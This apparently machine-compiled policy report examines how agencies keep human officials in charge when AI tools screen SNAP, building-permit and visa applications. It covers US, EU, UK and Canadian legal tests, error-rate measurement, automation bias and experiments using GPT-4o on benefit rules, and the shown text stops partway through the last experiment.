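# Human review of benefit and permit applications screened by AI

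## How applications are screened and reviewed

Most public agencies follow the same basic routine to decide applications, such as those for food benefits, health coverage or building permits. An applicant submits a form with supporting documents, staff check the file, and an official approves or refuses it. Some agencies have begun to use AI tools to help check files. These tools look for missing documents, signs that an applicant may not qualify, or mistakes by the agency's own staff. Many rely on generative AI models, such as large language models, which read documents and instructions and produce text or structured answers.

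An application for food benefits and an application to build a house in Seattle show where an AI screening tool fits. The food benefits come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which US states administer under federal rules.

### A SNAP application

Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Certification of Eligible Households*, a household can apply on the day it first contacts the office by filing a form with only a name, an address and a signature. Benefits and the agency's deadline both run from the filing date. A worker at the office, who may be a receptionist or a volunteer, then screens the form for urgent need. For instance, a household with less than $150 in monthly gross income and no more than $100 in cash and savings must have its benefits within seven days. Other eligible households that complete the process must have theirs within 30 days.

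An eligibility worker then interviews the household. The worker must do more than go over the form, and has to resolve any unclear or missing information with the household. The worker also verifies income, identity and residence, largely from documents such as pay stubs and rent receipts. If anything is missing, the agency must give the household at least 10 days to supply it and must help a cooperating household get it. The worker then determines whether the household is eligible and for how much.

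In some states, an experienced reviewer now checks the caseworker's preliminary determination before any money is paid, and sends the case back to the caseworker if it contains an error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes this step, called preauthorization review. States lack the staff to review every case this way. They choose cases at random, by simple thresholds such as a household of more than four members, or by a risk score, according to U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a case is to contain an error, but it does not show where the error is, so the reviewer still has to search for it.

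The last check comes after payment. State quality control reviewers re-examine about 50,000 cases a year nationwide, interviewing households again, and federal reviewers repeat about half of those reviews, according to *SNAP Quality Control* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program. These reviewers have more time and evidence than the caseworker had, and they sometimes learn things that nobody could have known at the time of the decision.

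### A permit to build a house

In Seattle, the applicant, often an architect or a builder, assembles forms, supporting documents and technical drawings. Staff at the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI) begin with intake screening, which focuses on whether the application has all the documents its type of project needs and whether those documents are complete (SDCI, 2026).

The next step is plan review, in which several SDCI teams and other departments, including the fire department, check the design against the land use code, the residential code and other building rules. A reviewer who finds a fault sends corrections to the applicant, who revises and resubmits. Each cycle takes about a month, according to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, and a typical small housing project goes through several at each stage. SDCI issues the permit at the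 end. *City's Construction Permitting Needs More Customer Focus and Consistency*, a report by the city's auditors (Alderson, Scoggin and Jones, 2023), found that the department did not actively track total review time, which would be needed to tell whether a new tool had shortened it.

A household can apply for SNAP by submitting a nearly blank form, and the agency's time limit for processing the application starts then. But a builder's permit application doesn't get past intake until the plans are complete.

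### Three questions about one file

Agencies often use the phrase "checking applications" for three different tasks: finding out whether an application is complete, whether it meets the rules, and whether the agency's own staff processed it correctly. A completeness check tests whether every required document and field is there, whatever the merits of the case. An eligibility pre-check gives a provisional answer on whether the application meets the rules, before staff decide.

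An application can pass one check and fail another. For example, a household may send in every pay stub the agency asked for and have an income low enough to qualify, but the caseworker enters its weekly wage as $130 instead of $310. The application is complete and the household is eligible, but the benefit amount is wrong. In another case, the caseworker may do everything properly, but the file leaves out a job the household never mentioned. Similarly, a permit application can include flawless drawings of a house that is too tall for its lot.

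An AI tool's good result on one kind of check is weak evidence that it will do well on another, because the checks involve different work. Checking completeness mostly means comparing a file with a list. Checking compliance means applying a legal rule to facts, and checking for staff errors means comparing the documents, the caseworker's entries and the written policy with one another. Seattle tested its tool, CivCheck, on completeness and compliance, and recommended a further pilot only for completeness.

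### Where a tool can sit

The earliest point at which AI can screen an application is before the applicant submits it. Seattle has this use in mind for CivCheck. Applicants would get quick feedback and fix what they could before the normal review. A wrong warning may lead an architect to redraw something that was fine or pay for a survey that the city would have waived. Some applicants the city interviewed worried that a poor tool would become one more hurdle. If the tool misses a fault, staff write the correction and the applicant loses a month, as would have happened without the tool.

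A pre-submission check poses an added risk for SNAP applicants. Software that held back an application until every document was attached would interfere with the household's right to file an incomplete one, and each day of waiting would delay the date from which benefits are counted.

A tool can also work at intake, on files that the agency has already received. *Reducing Payment Error Rates for SNAP* describes a browser extension that Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their services, built for Washington, DC, to alert caseworkers to inconsistent addresses. A wrong warning can lead to a letter demanding proof that the household does not need to give. If the household does not respond, and the agency has given it the required time and offers of help, the delay counts as the household's fault under the federal regulations in the eCFR. The household then loses its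 benefits for the month of application, even if it later qualifies. When the agency caused the delay, an eligible household gets that month's benefits retroactively. For a permit, a wrong warning that staff accept at intake puts the applicant through another cycle, while an overlooked gap means that plan reviewers receive a file they cannot finish reviewing.

The third position is after the preliminary determination, where the tool checks the caseworker's work as much as the applicant's information. U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates* cites Arizona as already having an expert team for the cases identified as riskiest from its data. Chohlas-Wood envisions a large language model at this stage that would compare the documents with the caseworker's entries and calculations, test the result against the state's written policy, and show a reviewer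 each specific discrepancy to confirm or dismiss. He has simulated this system but has not run it on live cases.

Dismissing a wrong warning takes the reviewer a few minutes (assumed to be five). Confirming one does real harm, because it makes a correct benefit incorrect or denies an eligible family. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center called a wrongful finding of ineligibility "devastating" for the people concerned. When an error is overlooked, the state pays the wrong amount. If the state later discovers the error, a household that received too much has to repay the excess, usually through smaller monthly benefits, while one that received too little has already gone without money it was due.

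### Measuring what a tool catches

In a hypothetical example, a state approves 100 SNAP applications at $200 a month each, or $20,000 a month in total. Twenty of the cases each contain one $100 error, with 12 households getting too much and 8 too little. Staff normally run ten kinds of checks on a case, and the agency has configured its tool to run seven of them. The tool's coverage, the share of staff checks it is configured to run, is 70%.

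The tool raises 18 flags, which are notices that a specific item may be missing, inconsistent or wrong. Twelve point to real errors, and the other 6 are false flags, raised on items that were correct. The tool fails to flag another 8 real errors, called missed errors. Suppose 5 of these 8 fall under the three kinds of check that the tool does not make.

| In the invented example | Number |
|---|---|
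| Real errors | 20 |
| Correct flags | 12 |
| False flags | 6 |
| Missed errors, within the tool's checks | 3 |
| Missed errors, outside the tool's checks | 5 |

The agency could announce that the tool caught 80% of errors (12 of the 15 it was configured to find) or 60% (12 of all 20). Both figures are accurate, but agencies will tend to use the first in press releases. The gap can be large in practice. In Seattle's intake test, 35 of the 90 reasons staff had rejected applications related to checks the tool was not configured to make.

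Published reports also define "false positive" differently. In most statistical writing, it means a flag raised when there is no problem. The City of Seattle calls that a "false negative" and uses "false positive" when the tool passed a design that a reviewer then sent back for correction. A reader comparing Seattle's false positive rate with another city's could easily confuse the two kinds of mistake. From here on, this report uses "false flag" for an unnecessary flag and "missed error" for a problem the tool failed to catch.

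SNAP has a measure of its own, the payment error rate: dollars overpaid plus dollars underpaid, as a share of all benefits issued. In the example that is ($1,200 + $800) / $20,000, or 10%. Overpayments and underpayments do not cancel, so the rate is 10% even though the state has overspent by only $400. The official calculation starts from the quality control sample and adjusts it statistically. It also ignores small discrepancies, with the threshold now at $58 a month, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026). (APHSA is the association of state and local human services agencies.)

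The same flags can lead to different error rates, depending on how reviewers handle them. If reviewers correct all 12 flagged errors and dismiss the 6 false flags, $800 of error remains and the rate falls to about 4%. If they accept every flag, and each false one leads them to change a correct benefit by $100, $1,400 of error remains and the rate is about 7%.

The payment error rate excludes applications that the state refuses. Quality control reviewers sample denied, suspended and terminated cases separately, and USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Report FY 2023* gives an error rate of 44.52% for them. That figure includes procedural faults, so it is not the share of households that states wrongly turned away. Because the payment error rate leaves out refusals, a state could improve it by refusing doubtful cases, and the rate would not show the harm. Code for America advises states to watch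 for such side effects, including backlogs and procedural denials.

### Error and fraud

The national payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, which USDA (2026) equates to $10.1 billion in combined overpayments and underpayments. The Trump administration calls these errors fraud, waste and abuse, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*, and anti-hunger advocates call that misleading. The advocates are right about what the rate measures. USDA (2025) itself stated that the previous year's rate was "not a measure of program fraud".

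Fraud requires deliberate deception, such as selling benefits for cash, while a payment error can be unintentional, as when an agency miscalculates a household's expenses or a client forgets to report a change in income. The categories overlap, since a household that hides a job on purpose will also be overpaid, but the payment error rate doesn't include common frauds such as the skimming of benefit cards. CBS News cites earlier data from the Government Accountability Office that put fraud losses at about $1 billion a year.

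A screening tool's flag marks a discrepancy but gives no information about its cause. A high risk score is even weaker evidence against anyone. Under the federal rules, a household's resemblance to an "error-prone" profile does not by itself mean that its verification is lacking.

### Why agencies want these tools, and who decides

Most of the demand for AI screening comes from workload. Bellevue, a city near Seattle, estimates that its staff spend about 20,000 hours a year answering permit inquiries, and it hopes to halve the number of resubmitted applications, according to *Bellevue Reports Early Success With AI Assisted Permitting* (2026) from MBAKS, a local builders' association. Denver has promised permit decisions within 180 days, with refunds of up to $10,000 in fees if it is late. Its planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork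 Problem Blocking America's Housing Permits*. Vendors emphasize reducing the number of correction cycles. In Missoula Current's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*, an executive of CivCheck's parent company says the material gains come from turning several cycles into one. These targets and sales claims are not measured results.

States also face financial pressure in SNAP, because those with error rates of 6% or more will begin to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. Feeding America (2026), a charity network, links the errors to outdated technology and staff shortages. Stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks also create time-consuming tasks, and states are giving some of these to AI, as Buffett told Axios.

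Bellevue and Denver both promise that people will continue to make the decisions. That promise is easy to keep if it only means that an official signs each decision, but it doesn't specify how much of the judgement the official still exercises. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of flags combined with risk scores, reviewers check only the flagged items in a case. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but it means the tool determines which parts of the file get a second look. Income from an undisclosed job leaves no trace in the documents, so reviewers would not look for it. Reviewers may also accept a false flag when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias.

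The central question about any of these tools is whether the official still makes the decision. That requires the official to have the file, the time and the authority to reach a different answer from the tool's, and to do so in some cases.

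## Deciding which judgements must stay with staff

Federal SNAP law protects the official's role mainly by specifying who employs that official. The tests in European and British law depend on how much a person contributes to the decision, and those in Canada's federal rules depend on how much harm the decision could do. An agency needs to apply these tests before it builds a screening tool, because they limit what the tool may do without a person.

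### Who may certify a SNAP household

Under the U.S. Code's *Administration* section on SNAP, states must use merit-system staff, who are public employees hired under civil service standards, to certify households. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Program administration and personnel requirements* requires these employees to conduct the interviews too, and bars volunteers and other outsiders from doing either task. There are exceptions for disaster victims, households in rural Alaska and some people on federal disability or old-age payments. According to USDA, certification includes deciding whether a household is eligible and for how much, and making changes to a case that may affect either.

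The personnel rule does not mention software, but USDA has treated bots as non-merit staff, as APHSA's *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* explains. A bot may therefore scan documents or match data but may not determine eligibility. States still find it hard to tell which tasks a bot may do. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that federal rules reserve benefit determinations for merit staff while also requiring agencies to outsource technology.

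An employment rule makes a public employee responsible for each case, but a merit employee can comply with it while accepting every recommendation after a few seconds.

The merit-staff requirement may loosen. USDA told states in a May memo, *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), that it was reviewing the requirement in light of new federal personnel guidance, and invited them to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify households. A farm bill that the House passed in April would expand such staffing by law, according to APHSA's *Farm Bill Proposed Text Summary House Version* (2026). Under the February draft, summarized in APHSA's *Proposed Farm Bill SNAP Provisions Summary* (2026), a state could use the new authority when emergencies, among other causes, led to delays. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group that opposes the change, acknowledges that the proposal prohibits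 incentives for contractors to delay or deny benefits, but objects that hiring contractors would no longer count as a "major change", of which a state must notify USDA.

None of this is law yet. A Senate committee acted on its own farm bill in September, and Congress last enacted one in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). If Congress let contractors certify households, USDA would have a weaker case for excluding bots on the ground that they are not merit staff.

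### What states may automate

States must notify USDA when they substantially increase their reliance on automation for work that merit staff used to do. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists kinds of automation that require only notice. Three of its examples leave staff with very different roles.

| State | What the bot does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Prepares some renewal applications and flags mismatches | Review the case and recertify the household |
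| Illinois | Processes periodic reports that show no change | Handle incomplete reports and reported changes |
| Texas | Matches death records and triggers a notice of adverse action to one-person households | No staff step listed before the notice |

The Texas bot acts only on a perfect match, so it exercises little judgement. But a mistaken death record could still start the process of ending a living person's benefits, and that person would have to object. USDA's list therefore does not reserve every adverse step for staff.

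A state needs USDA's approval before it starts using AI or any automation not on the list. The memo applies this rule to software that flags case records for extra review, so even a tool that only points out possible errors to a reviewer needs approval. The state must explain how the tool will affect access to the program and the duties of merit staff, and how it will limit bias. It must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit the tool's individual actions when a household appeals.

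The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has asked whether Michigan went through federal approval before it used AI on SNAP cases, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The group has not established a violation.

A state that wanted a model to certify households by itself would need an exception to the statute, which would require a demonstration project. According to APHSA, such a project must be cost neutral, include a robust evaluation, last no more than five years and affect no more than 15% of the population.

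### The 2024 framework

USDA (2024) gives the most detailed federal advice on what the human reviewer should do, in a framework for its nutrition programs. It recommends that AI never directly deny, reduce or end benefits. A trained caseworker should validate each recommended denial, rather than just watch a batch of cases run, and be accountable for it. The caseworker should have the authority to override the tool and a workload that leaves time for scrutiny. If an agency finds staff accepting outputs without proper scrutiny, it should stop using the AI until it has redesigned the process and retrained them.

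The framework's standing is now weak. USDA wrote it to comply with Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and took its risk categories from a White House budget office memo that the office has since replaced. USDA's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) follows the new memo. The department does not appear to have withdrawn the framework, but neither its 2025 memo on automation nor its 2026 memo on staffing cites it. States can still use the framework as a sensible design guide, but it is not binding. The merit-staff and hearing requirements apply regardless of the framework.

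### Notice and hearings

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could no longer stop welfare payments without first giving recipients notice with reasons, and then a hearing at which they could speak, present evidence and confront adverse witnesses. The Court also required an impartial person to decide on the evidence and the legal rules, and to state the reasons.

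The ruling allows software to help prepare a case, but the agency has to be able to defend the result without relying on the software's authority. A household can contest a notice showing that the agency counted a $400 pay stub twice, but it has nothing to contest if the only reason given is a model's output that it is ineligible.

*Goldberg* concerned people already receiving aid. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court noted that it had never held that applicants have the same constitutional protection. Federal SNAP law gives applicants some protection, because any household harmed by a state's action on its participation can get a fair hearing. But households can keep receiving benefits during an appeal only if the state cut those benefits partway through an approved period and they appeal in time. A wrongly refused applicant goes without food benefits until the state corrects its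 mistake, so a false flag can do more harm at application than in the middle of an approved period.

Hearings also depend on people asking for them. Ho and colleagues argue that a few plaintiffs cannot police systems that process cases on this scale, and that due process should require agencies to evaluate their tools. They build on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court weighed the individual's interest against the government's, along with the risk of a wrongful deprivation and the value of extra safeguards. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't say much about that risk. The argument is persuasive, but it is still a proposed reading of *Mathews*, and Ho and colleagues concede that the case does not make the duty explicit.

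### When a score becomes the decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Consent, contractual necessity or a law with suitable safeguards can justify an exception. A benefits agency will usually have to rely on a law. Having an official sign the result seemed simpler, because the decision would then not be based "solely" on automated processing.

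The EU Court of Justice made that harder in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, whom the lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have to.

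The case concerned a private company's score and a loan contract, so it doesn't settle how Article 22 applies to a benefits office's own software. Its reasoning applies most easily to a tool that labels applicants "likely ineligible" when officials nearly always refuse the people it labels. It applies poorly to a flag for a pay stub from the wrong month, because an official can check the flag against the document.

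The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An agency could argue that its officials agree with the tool 98% of the time because the tool is right 98% of the time. To be convincing, it would need evidence that officials examined the files and would have noticed the 2% of cases the tool got wrong.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim that assistance. Systems that pose no significant risk are exempt, for instance because they only perform a preparatory or narrow procedural task. Examples in the law's introductory text include sorting incoming documents, detecting duplicates, indexing files and translating. A completeness check that sorts documents may well qualify for the exemption. An eligibility pre-check that proposes an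 answer is much less likely to, because it is meant to influence the outcome.

The exception never covers systems that profile people, meaning systems that use personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation or behavior. A risk score for individual households would probably count as profiling, even if it only set the order in which staff reviewed cases.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias. The agency using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require an official to work through each benefit case independently, so an agency could comply with it and still have reviewers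 who rarely look beyond the system's flags.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this category, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the main legal limits on a European benefits agency are the GDPR and national law.

### Building permits

Building permits do not appear on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Act's introductory text describes essential assistance as healthcare, social security, social services and housing assistance, and a building permit is hard to fit under any of these, so software that checks permit applications would normally fall outside the high-risk rules. The GDPR can still protect a homeowner if software alone refuses their application, but it does not protect a development company in the same way.

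National law may be stricter. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a law authorizes it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. A decision that applies a fixed height limit could meet those conditions, but a decision on a discretionary exemption could not.

The SNAP rules do not apply to permits in the United States, where local codes govern. Many cities base their codes on the International Building Code, which requires the building official to examine applications or "cause" them to be examined. The official must reject non-conforming plans in writing, with reasons. This wording does not rule out using software in the examination, but it makes the official responsible for the refusal.

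### The British and Canadian tests

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act sets no minimum review time or number of overrides for involvement to be meaningful. An official who reads the file and can change the result has a good claim to be meaningfully involved, unlike one who signs a list of results.

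Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK agency may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data, which many benefit applications contain.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, avoids the dispute over "solely" by covering systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system at one of four levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, where effects are modest and usually reversible, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. This rule is clearer than the British test, though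 much depends on how departments score their own systems. The directive does not bind provinces or cities, so it does not cover municipal permits.

### Choosing what the tool may do

A tool that only flags specific discrepancies fits most easily within all of these rules. The official can compare each flag with the file, and ignoring a flag doesn't change the case. An agency can lose this advantage by adding a summary verdict such as "likely ineligible", which makes it easier for the official to accept a conclusion without checking the steps behind it.

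In SNAP, letting the tool request documents is a bigger step than it looks, because a household that fails to answer a request can lose its benefits. States may not invent new eligibility requirements, but the U.S. Code lets them verify whatever factors they consider necessary, so federal law won't stop every excessive request. It is safer for the tool to draft the request and a caseworker to confirm that the document is missing and that the rules call for it. USDA recognized this danger in its 2024 framework and asked agencies to explain refusals for missing paperwork as fully as any other denial.

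Automated refusal is the hardest output to justify because it leaves applicants to get the tool's mistakes corrected, and they may not know what went wrong or have the money to wait. Some agencies therefore consider approve-only automation, in which the tool can accept straightforward applications but must pass every other case to an official.

Approve-only designs protect applicants from a machine's refusal, but wrong approvals can also do harm. A household that the tool wrongly approves for SNAP may have to repay the money, and the 2024 framework advised human review of approvals for that reason. Wrongly approving a building can endanger its occupants and neighbors, and tearing out a finished wall costs more than correcting a drawing. Approve-only automation suits decisions that rest on fixed rules and that the agency can reverse cheaply. In SNAP, it would also conflict with the merit-staff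 rule, since finding a household eligible is part of certification.

The agency must then decide when the official sees the tool's output. An official who forms a view first gives the agency an independent judgement to compare with the tool's, but must read the whole file, which uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. An official who sees the flags first works faster but may check only the flagged items. Research on how often reviewers correct a faulty tool appears later in this report. Preauthorization review combines the two orders, because the caseworker decides before the tool runs and the second reviewer starts from its flags. An agency could also hide the flags from second reviewers in a random sample of cases and compare their findings with those of reviewers who saw the flags.

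Finally, someone has to sign the decision. In SNAP that person must be a merit employee, and signing should mean that the employee can explain the result at a hearing from the documents and the rules. That requires a record of what the tool flagged, what the reviewer checked and why the reviewer agreed or disagreed, as well as skill that doesn't depend on the tool. The 2024 framework's example is calculating benefits, which staff should be able to do unaided before they judge a tool's answer.

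### Canada's visitor-visa triage

Canada's immigration department has used approve-only automation on a large scale. It began piloting the system in 2018 on online visitor-visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 extended it to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada. The department developed the sorting rules partly by analyzing past applications and officers' decisions on them.

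The system first separates routine applications from more complex ones. It can find a routine applicant eligible, which mostly means that the person appears to be a genuine visitor who will leave on time. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible, for example by looking for a criminal record or security concern, and makes the final decision. For every other application, an officer assesses eligibility as well. The department's impact assessment placed the system at the second of the directive's four levels, which allows automated decisions.

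Critics objected to such systems from the start. In *Bots at the Gate* (2018), Petra Molnar and Lex Gill warned that automation in immigration could reproduce past discrimination and hide the reasons for decisions from applicants. If officers used to be harsher on applicants from certain countries, fewer applications from those countries may count as routine under rules derived from the officers' decisions. Critics also worry that officers will be more suspicious of files that the system has not cleared.

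The department replies that the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, and that officers decide the remaining applications on their merits. It adds that routine files are processed faster, which frees officers for complex ones. These points answer the charge that a machine turns people away, but do not fully answer the complaint about unequal treatment.

Suppose two groups each include 450 applicants who deserve a visa, and officers wrongly refuse 10% of the deserving applicants they assess. Without the system, each group has 45 wrongful refusals. If the system clears 360 deserving applicants in the first group but only 180 in the second, officers wrongly refuse 9 of the remaining 90 in the first group and 27 of the remaining 270 in the second. Both groups have fewer wrongful refusals than before, but the second has three times as many as the first, even though the system refuses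 nobody.

If officers also become more suspicious of uncleared files and wrongly refuse 20% of the deserving applicants, the second group has 54 wrongful refusals, more than it had without the system. The dispute is therefore largely about how officers treat the files left to them. The department could test this by mixing a random sample of unlabelled cleared files into officers' normal work and comparing the refusal rates with those from before the system.

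Applicants will find it difficult to raise the issue in court. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a work-permit case, the applicant objected to the use of AI and of Chinook, a separate software tool that helps officers process files. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and said it would judge the decision's reasonableness whether or not AI had contributed. A court that takes this approach can overturn a badly reasoned refusal, but it has little reason to ask why the system sent one applicant to an officer for a full assessment and cleared another.

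## How a model checks an application

A screening tool typically identifies each document, extracts its main facts, compares them with the form and with other documents, and then applies a rule. An early mistake carries through to the final flag, which may look as convincing as a correct one. An official can check the flag against the file only if the tool has recorded where each fact came from.

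Suppose a SNAP applicant earns $800 before tax every two weeks. She uploads a pay stub, and the caseworker mistakenly enters $800 as her monthly wage. U.S. Digital Response found that wage and salary data account for 43% of erroneous SNAP payments, according to Route Fifty's *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates* (2026).

### One pay stub, step by step

The tool first identifies each uploaded document. Applicants often send phone photos with meaningless file names, so it has to tell a pay stub from a bank statement or a lease, and check that the image is legible. If it mistakes a pay stub for a bank statement, it will look for the wrong facts.

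The tool then extracts the fields. This stub shows the applicant's name, her employer, a pay period of September 1 to 14, gross pay of $800, take-home pay of $690, and earnings of $14,400 so far this year. SNAP counts wages before tax, so the tool has to pick the $800. Generative models are useful here because they can handle layouts nobody has described to them, while older extraction software often needs a template for each layout.

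The tool has to compare pay periods as well as amounts, because both the stub and the form show $800 and comparing only the amounts would reveal nothing wrong. Other documents can help confirm that the tool read the stub correctly. If the applicant's previous stub shows $13,600 for the year so far, the year-to-date totals on the two stubs differ by exactly $800, so the tool is unlikely to have misread the gross pay.

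Next, the model applies the income rules. Federal rules allow states to convert a fortnightly wage to a monthly one by multiplying it by 2.15, because most months are longer than four weeks. States then deduct 20% of earned income before calculating the benefit.

| | As entered | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gross monthly wage | $800 | $1,720 |
| 20% deduction | $160 | $344 |
| Countable earnings, before other deductions | $640 | $1,376 |

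The entry leaves out $736 a month of countable income. SNAP benefits generally fall by 30 cents for each extra dollar of net income, so the household would get about $221 a month too much if its other deductions stayed the same. Over a six-month approval that comes to about $1,325.

The reviewer should see a flag along these lines:

> The recorded monthly wage may be too low. The pay stub shows gross pay of $800 for September 1–14, but the case record shows $800 a month. If the applicant continues to earn $800 every two weeks, the monthly figure is $800 × 2.15 = $1,720. The pay schedule and whether the job is continuing still need to be confirmed.

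The tool flags the $800 for confirmation because the figure could be right. If the job ended on September 14 and this was the applicant's only paycheck of the month, the state should not convert it as though she had a full month's wages. Changing the figure automatically would then cut her benefit by mistake.

Finally, the reviewer needs to see the evidence. U.S. Digital Response recommends that case management systems display a document such as a pay stub next to the field it supports. The reviewer can then settle this flag in seconds by comparing the pay period with the wage entry. If they have to search through five attachments, they may be tempted to accept the flag unchecked.

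Even a modest aid may save time. *Shoulder to Shoulder* reports that processing time fell by around 13% in Code for America's four-week pilot of its browser extension for Washington, DC. Caseworkers also reported in weekly surveys that the extension helped them make more accurate determinations. Their reports are weaker evidence than a check of the determinations themselves, and the pilot was very small, with seven caseworkers and four supervisors.

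### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

A generative model could extract the facts from the pay stub and leave the calculation to a deterministic check, a fixed rule that always gives the same answer for the same data. Seattle's CivCheck applies this design to building plans. Alternatively, an agency could give the model the whole file and the policy manual and ask it whether the case complies. Chohlas-Wood's simulated reviewer is closer to the second design.

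Fixed rules work well for arithmetic, deadlines and income limits. An agency can test them on cases with known answers before using them, and a caseworker can explain the result at a hearing by showing the formula. But the rules depend on the data they receive. If the tool extracted the take-home pay of $690, the rule would multiply it correctly and still arrive at the wrong figure, $1,483.50. The rules also cover only situations that somebody anticipated. A house cleaner's handwritten invoice may not show a pay period, so the rule can't convert the amount.

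A model that judges compliance itself can handle less orderly evidence. Suppose an employer writes that an applicant's hours will halve after the harvest. The model can recognize that the policy on expected income applies, even if nobody has written a rule for harvest workers. It can also overlook an exception or apply a requirement that isn't in the policy. These mistakes take longer to catch than arithmetic errors. Anyone can quickly check $800 × 2.15, but a caseworker who doubts that the state requires a landlord's letter has to find and read the section of the manual that covers it.

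| Failure | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Misread scan | The tool reads $800 as $300 | The figure in the flag differs from the image. If the misreading happens to match the form, no flag appears |
| Outdated policy | The tool applies last year's income limit | Similar cases get the same wrong result from the day the limit changed |
| Invented requirement | The tool asks for a landlord's letter that the state does not require | The flag cites no policy, or cites a passage that does not contain the requirement |
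| Inconsistent answers | The tool flags a file on Monday and passes it on Tuesday | Staff notice only if they run the same file more than once |

Misread scans and outdated policy affect both designs. With fixed rules, an outdated income limit causes the same mistake in every case it affects, so the pattern is easier to find and simple to correct. A model may apply the old limit in some cases and the new one in others. Neither design can detect a job if nothing in the file points to it.

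Agencies can combine fixed rules with a model. The rules should do the calculations and apply the limits, while the model extracts data and points out text that a caseworker needs to read. When the model flags a policy issue, it should quote the passage it relies on and give its effective date. The caseworker can then check the passage, though an accurate quotation can still omit an exception on the next page.

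### The Georgetown experiments

Someone must turn hundreds of pages of policy into fixed rules and keep them current. In Kennan, Singh and colleagues (2025), *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a state practitioner describes updating the code in older benefit systems as "a scramble". The Georgetown University team ran four experiments to test whether language models could help. They began in June 2024 and finished the analysis in February 2025, so the models are now old. They used GPT-4o and the ChatGPT and Gemini chatbots of the time, which ran on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

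The first experiment asked the models questions such as who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas, without giving them any policy documents. Two evaluators scored the answers out of five. Answers about overall eligibility averaged 4.2 for being current and specific to the state, but only 2.0 for completeness. When the models were wrong, they often sounded confident.

In the second experiment, the team gave GPT-4o official policy manuals through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. GPT-4o produced 228 answers about SNAP and Medicaid, covering six states for each program. On SNAP, state averages ranged from 4.2 to 4.8 for accuracy but from 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness. An accurate but incomplete answer can be harmful in screening, because the missing part may be the exception that makes an applicant eligible.

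GPT-4o gave a much worse answer when the team asked for Georgia's SNAP eligibility criteria. It listed being 53 to 59 years old and already receiving SNAP, apparently confusing the eligibility criteria with rules about work. A tool that applied this list would flag an eligible 30-year-old as ineligible, and the reviewer would see a requirement that seemed to come from the state's manual.

In the third, narrower experiment, Kennan and colleagues wrote a template with blanks for values such as income limits and deductions, and asked GPT-4o to fill it in for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the manuals, it got none of the income or asset limits right in any state. With them, it filled in nearly everything correctly. One exception was Georgia's certification period (how long an approval lasts). The relevant passage was missing from the team's database, but GPT-4o still gave a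 value, which was wrong.

This result supports using a model to help prepare fixed rules. People decide which values the system needs, the model finds them, and staff can check each one against the manual before any applicant's case depends on it. Experts still have to work on the template, which must capture links between rules, such as a different income test for households with an elderly or disabled member.

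In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. The team gave it a verified policy excerpt and compared three approaches:

- A short prompt produced unstable code that gave incorrect results. In one place the program relied on an applicant's school status, which it had never asked for.
- A detailed prompt, which spelled out how to handle inputs, exceptions and testing, produced the best code, but the results were only partly correct.
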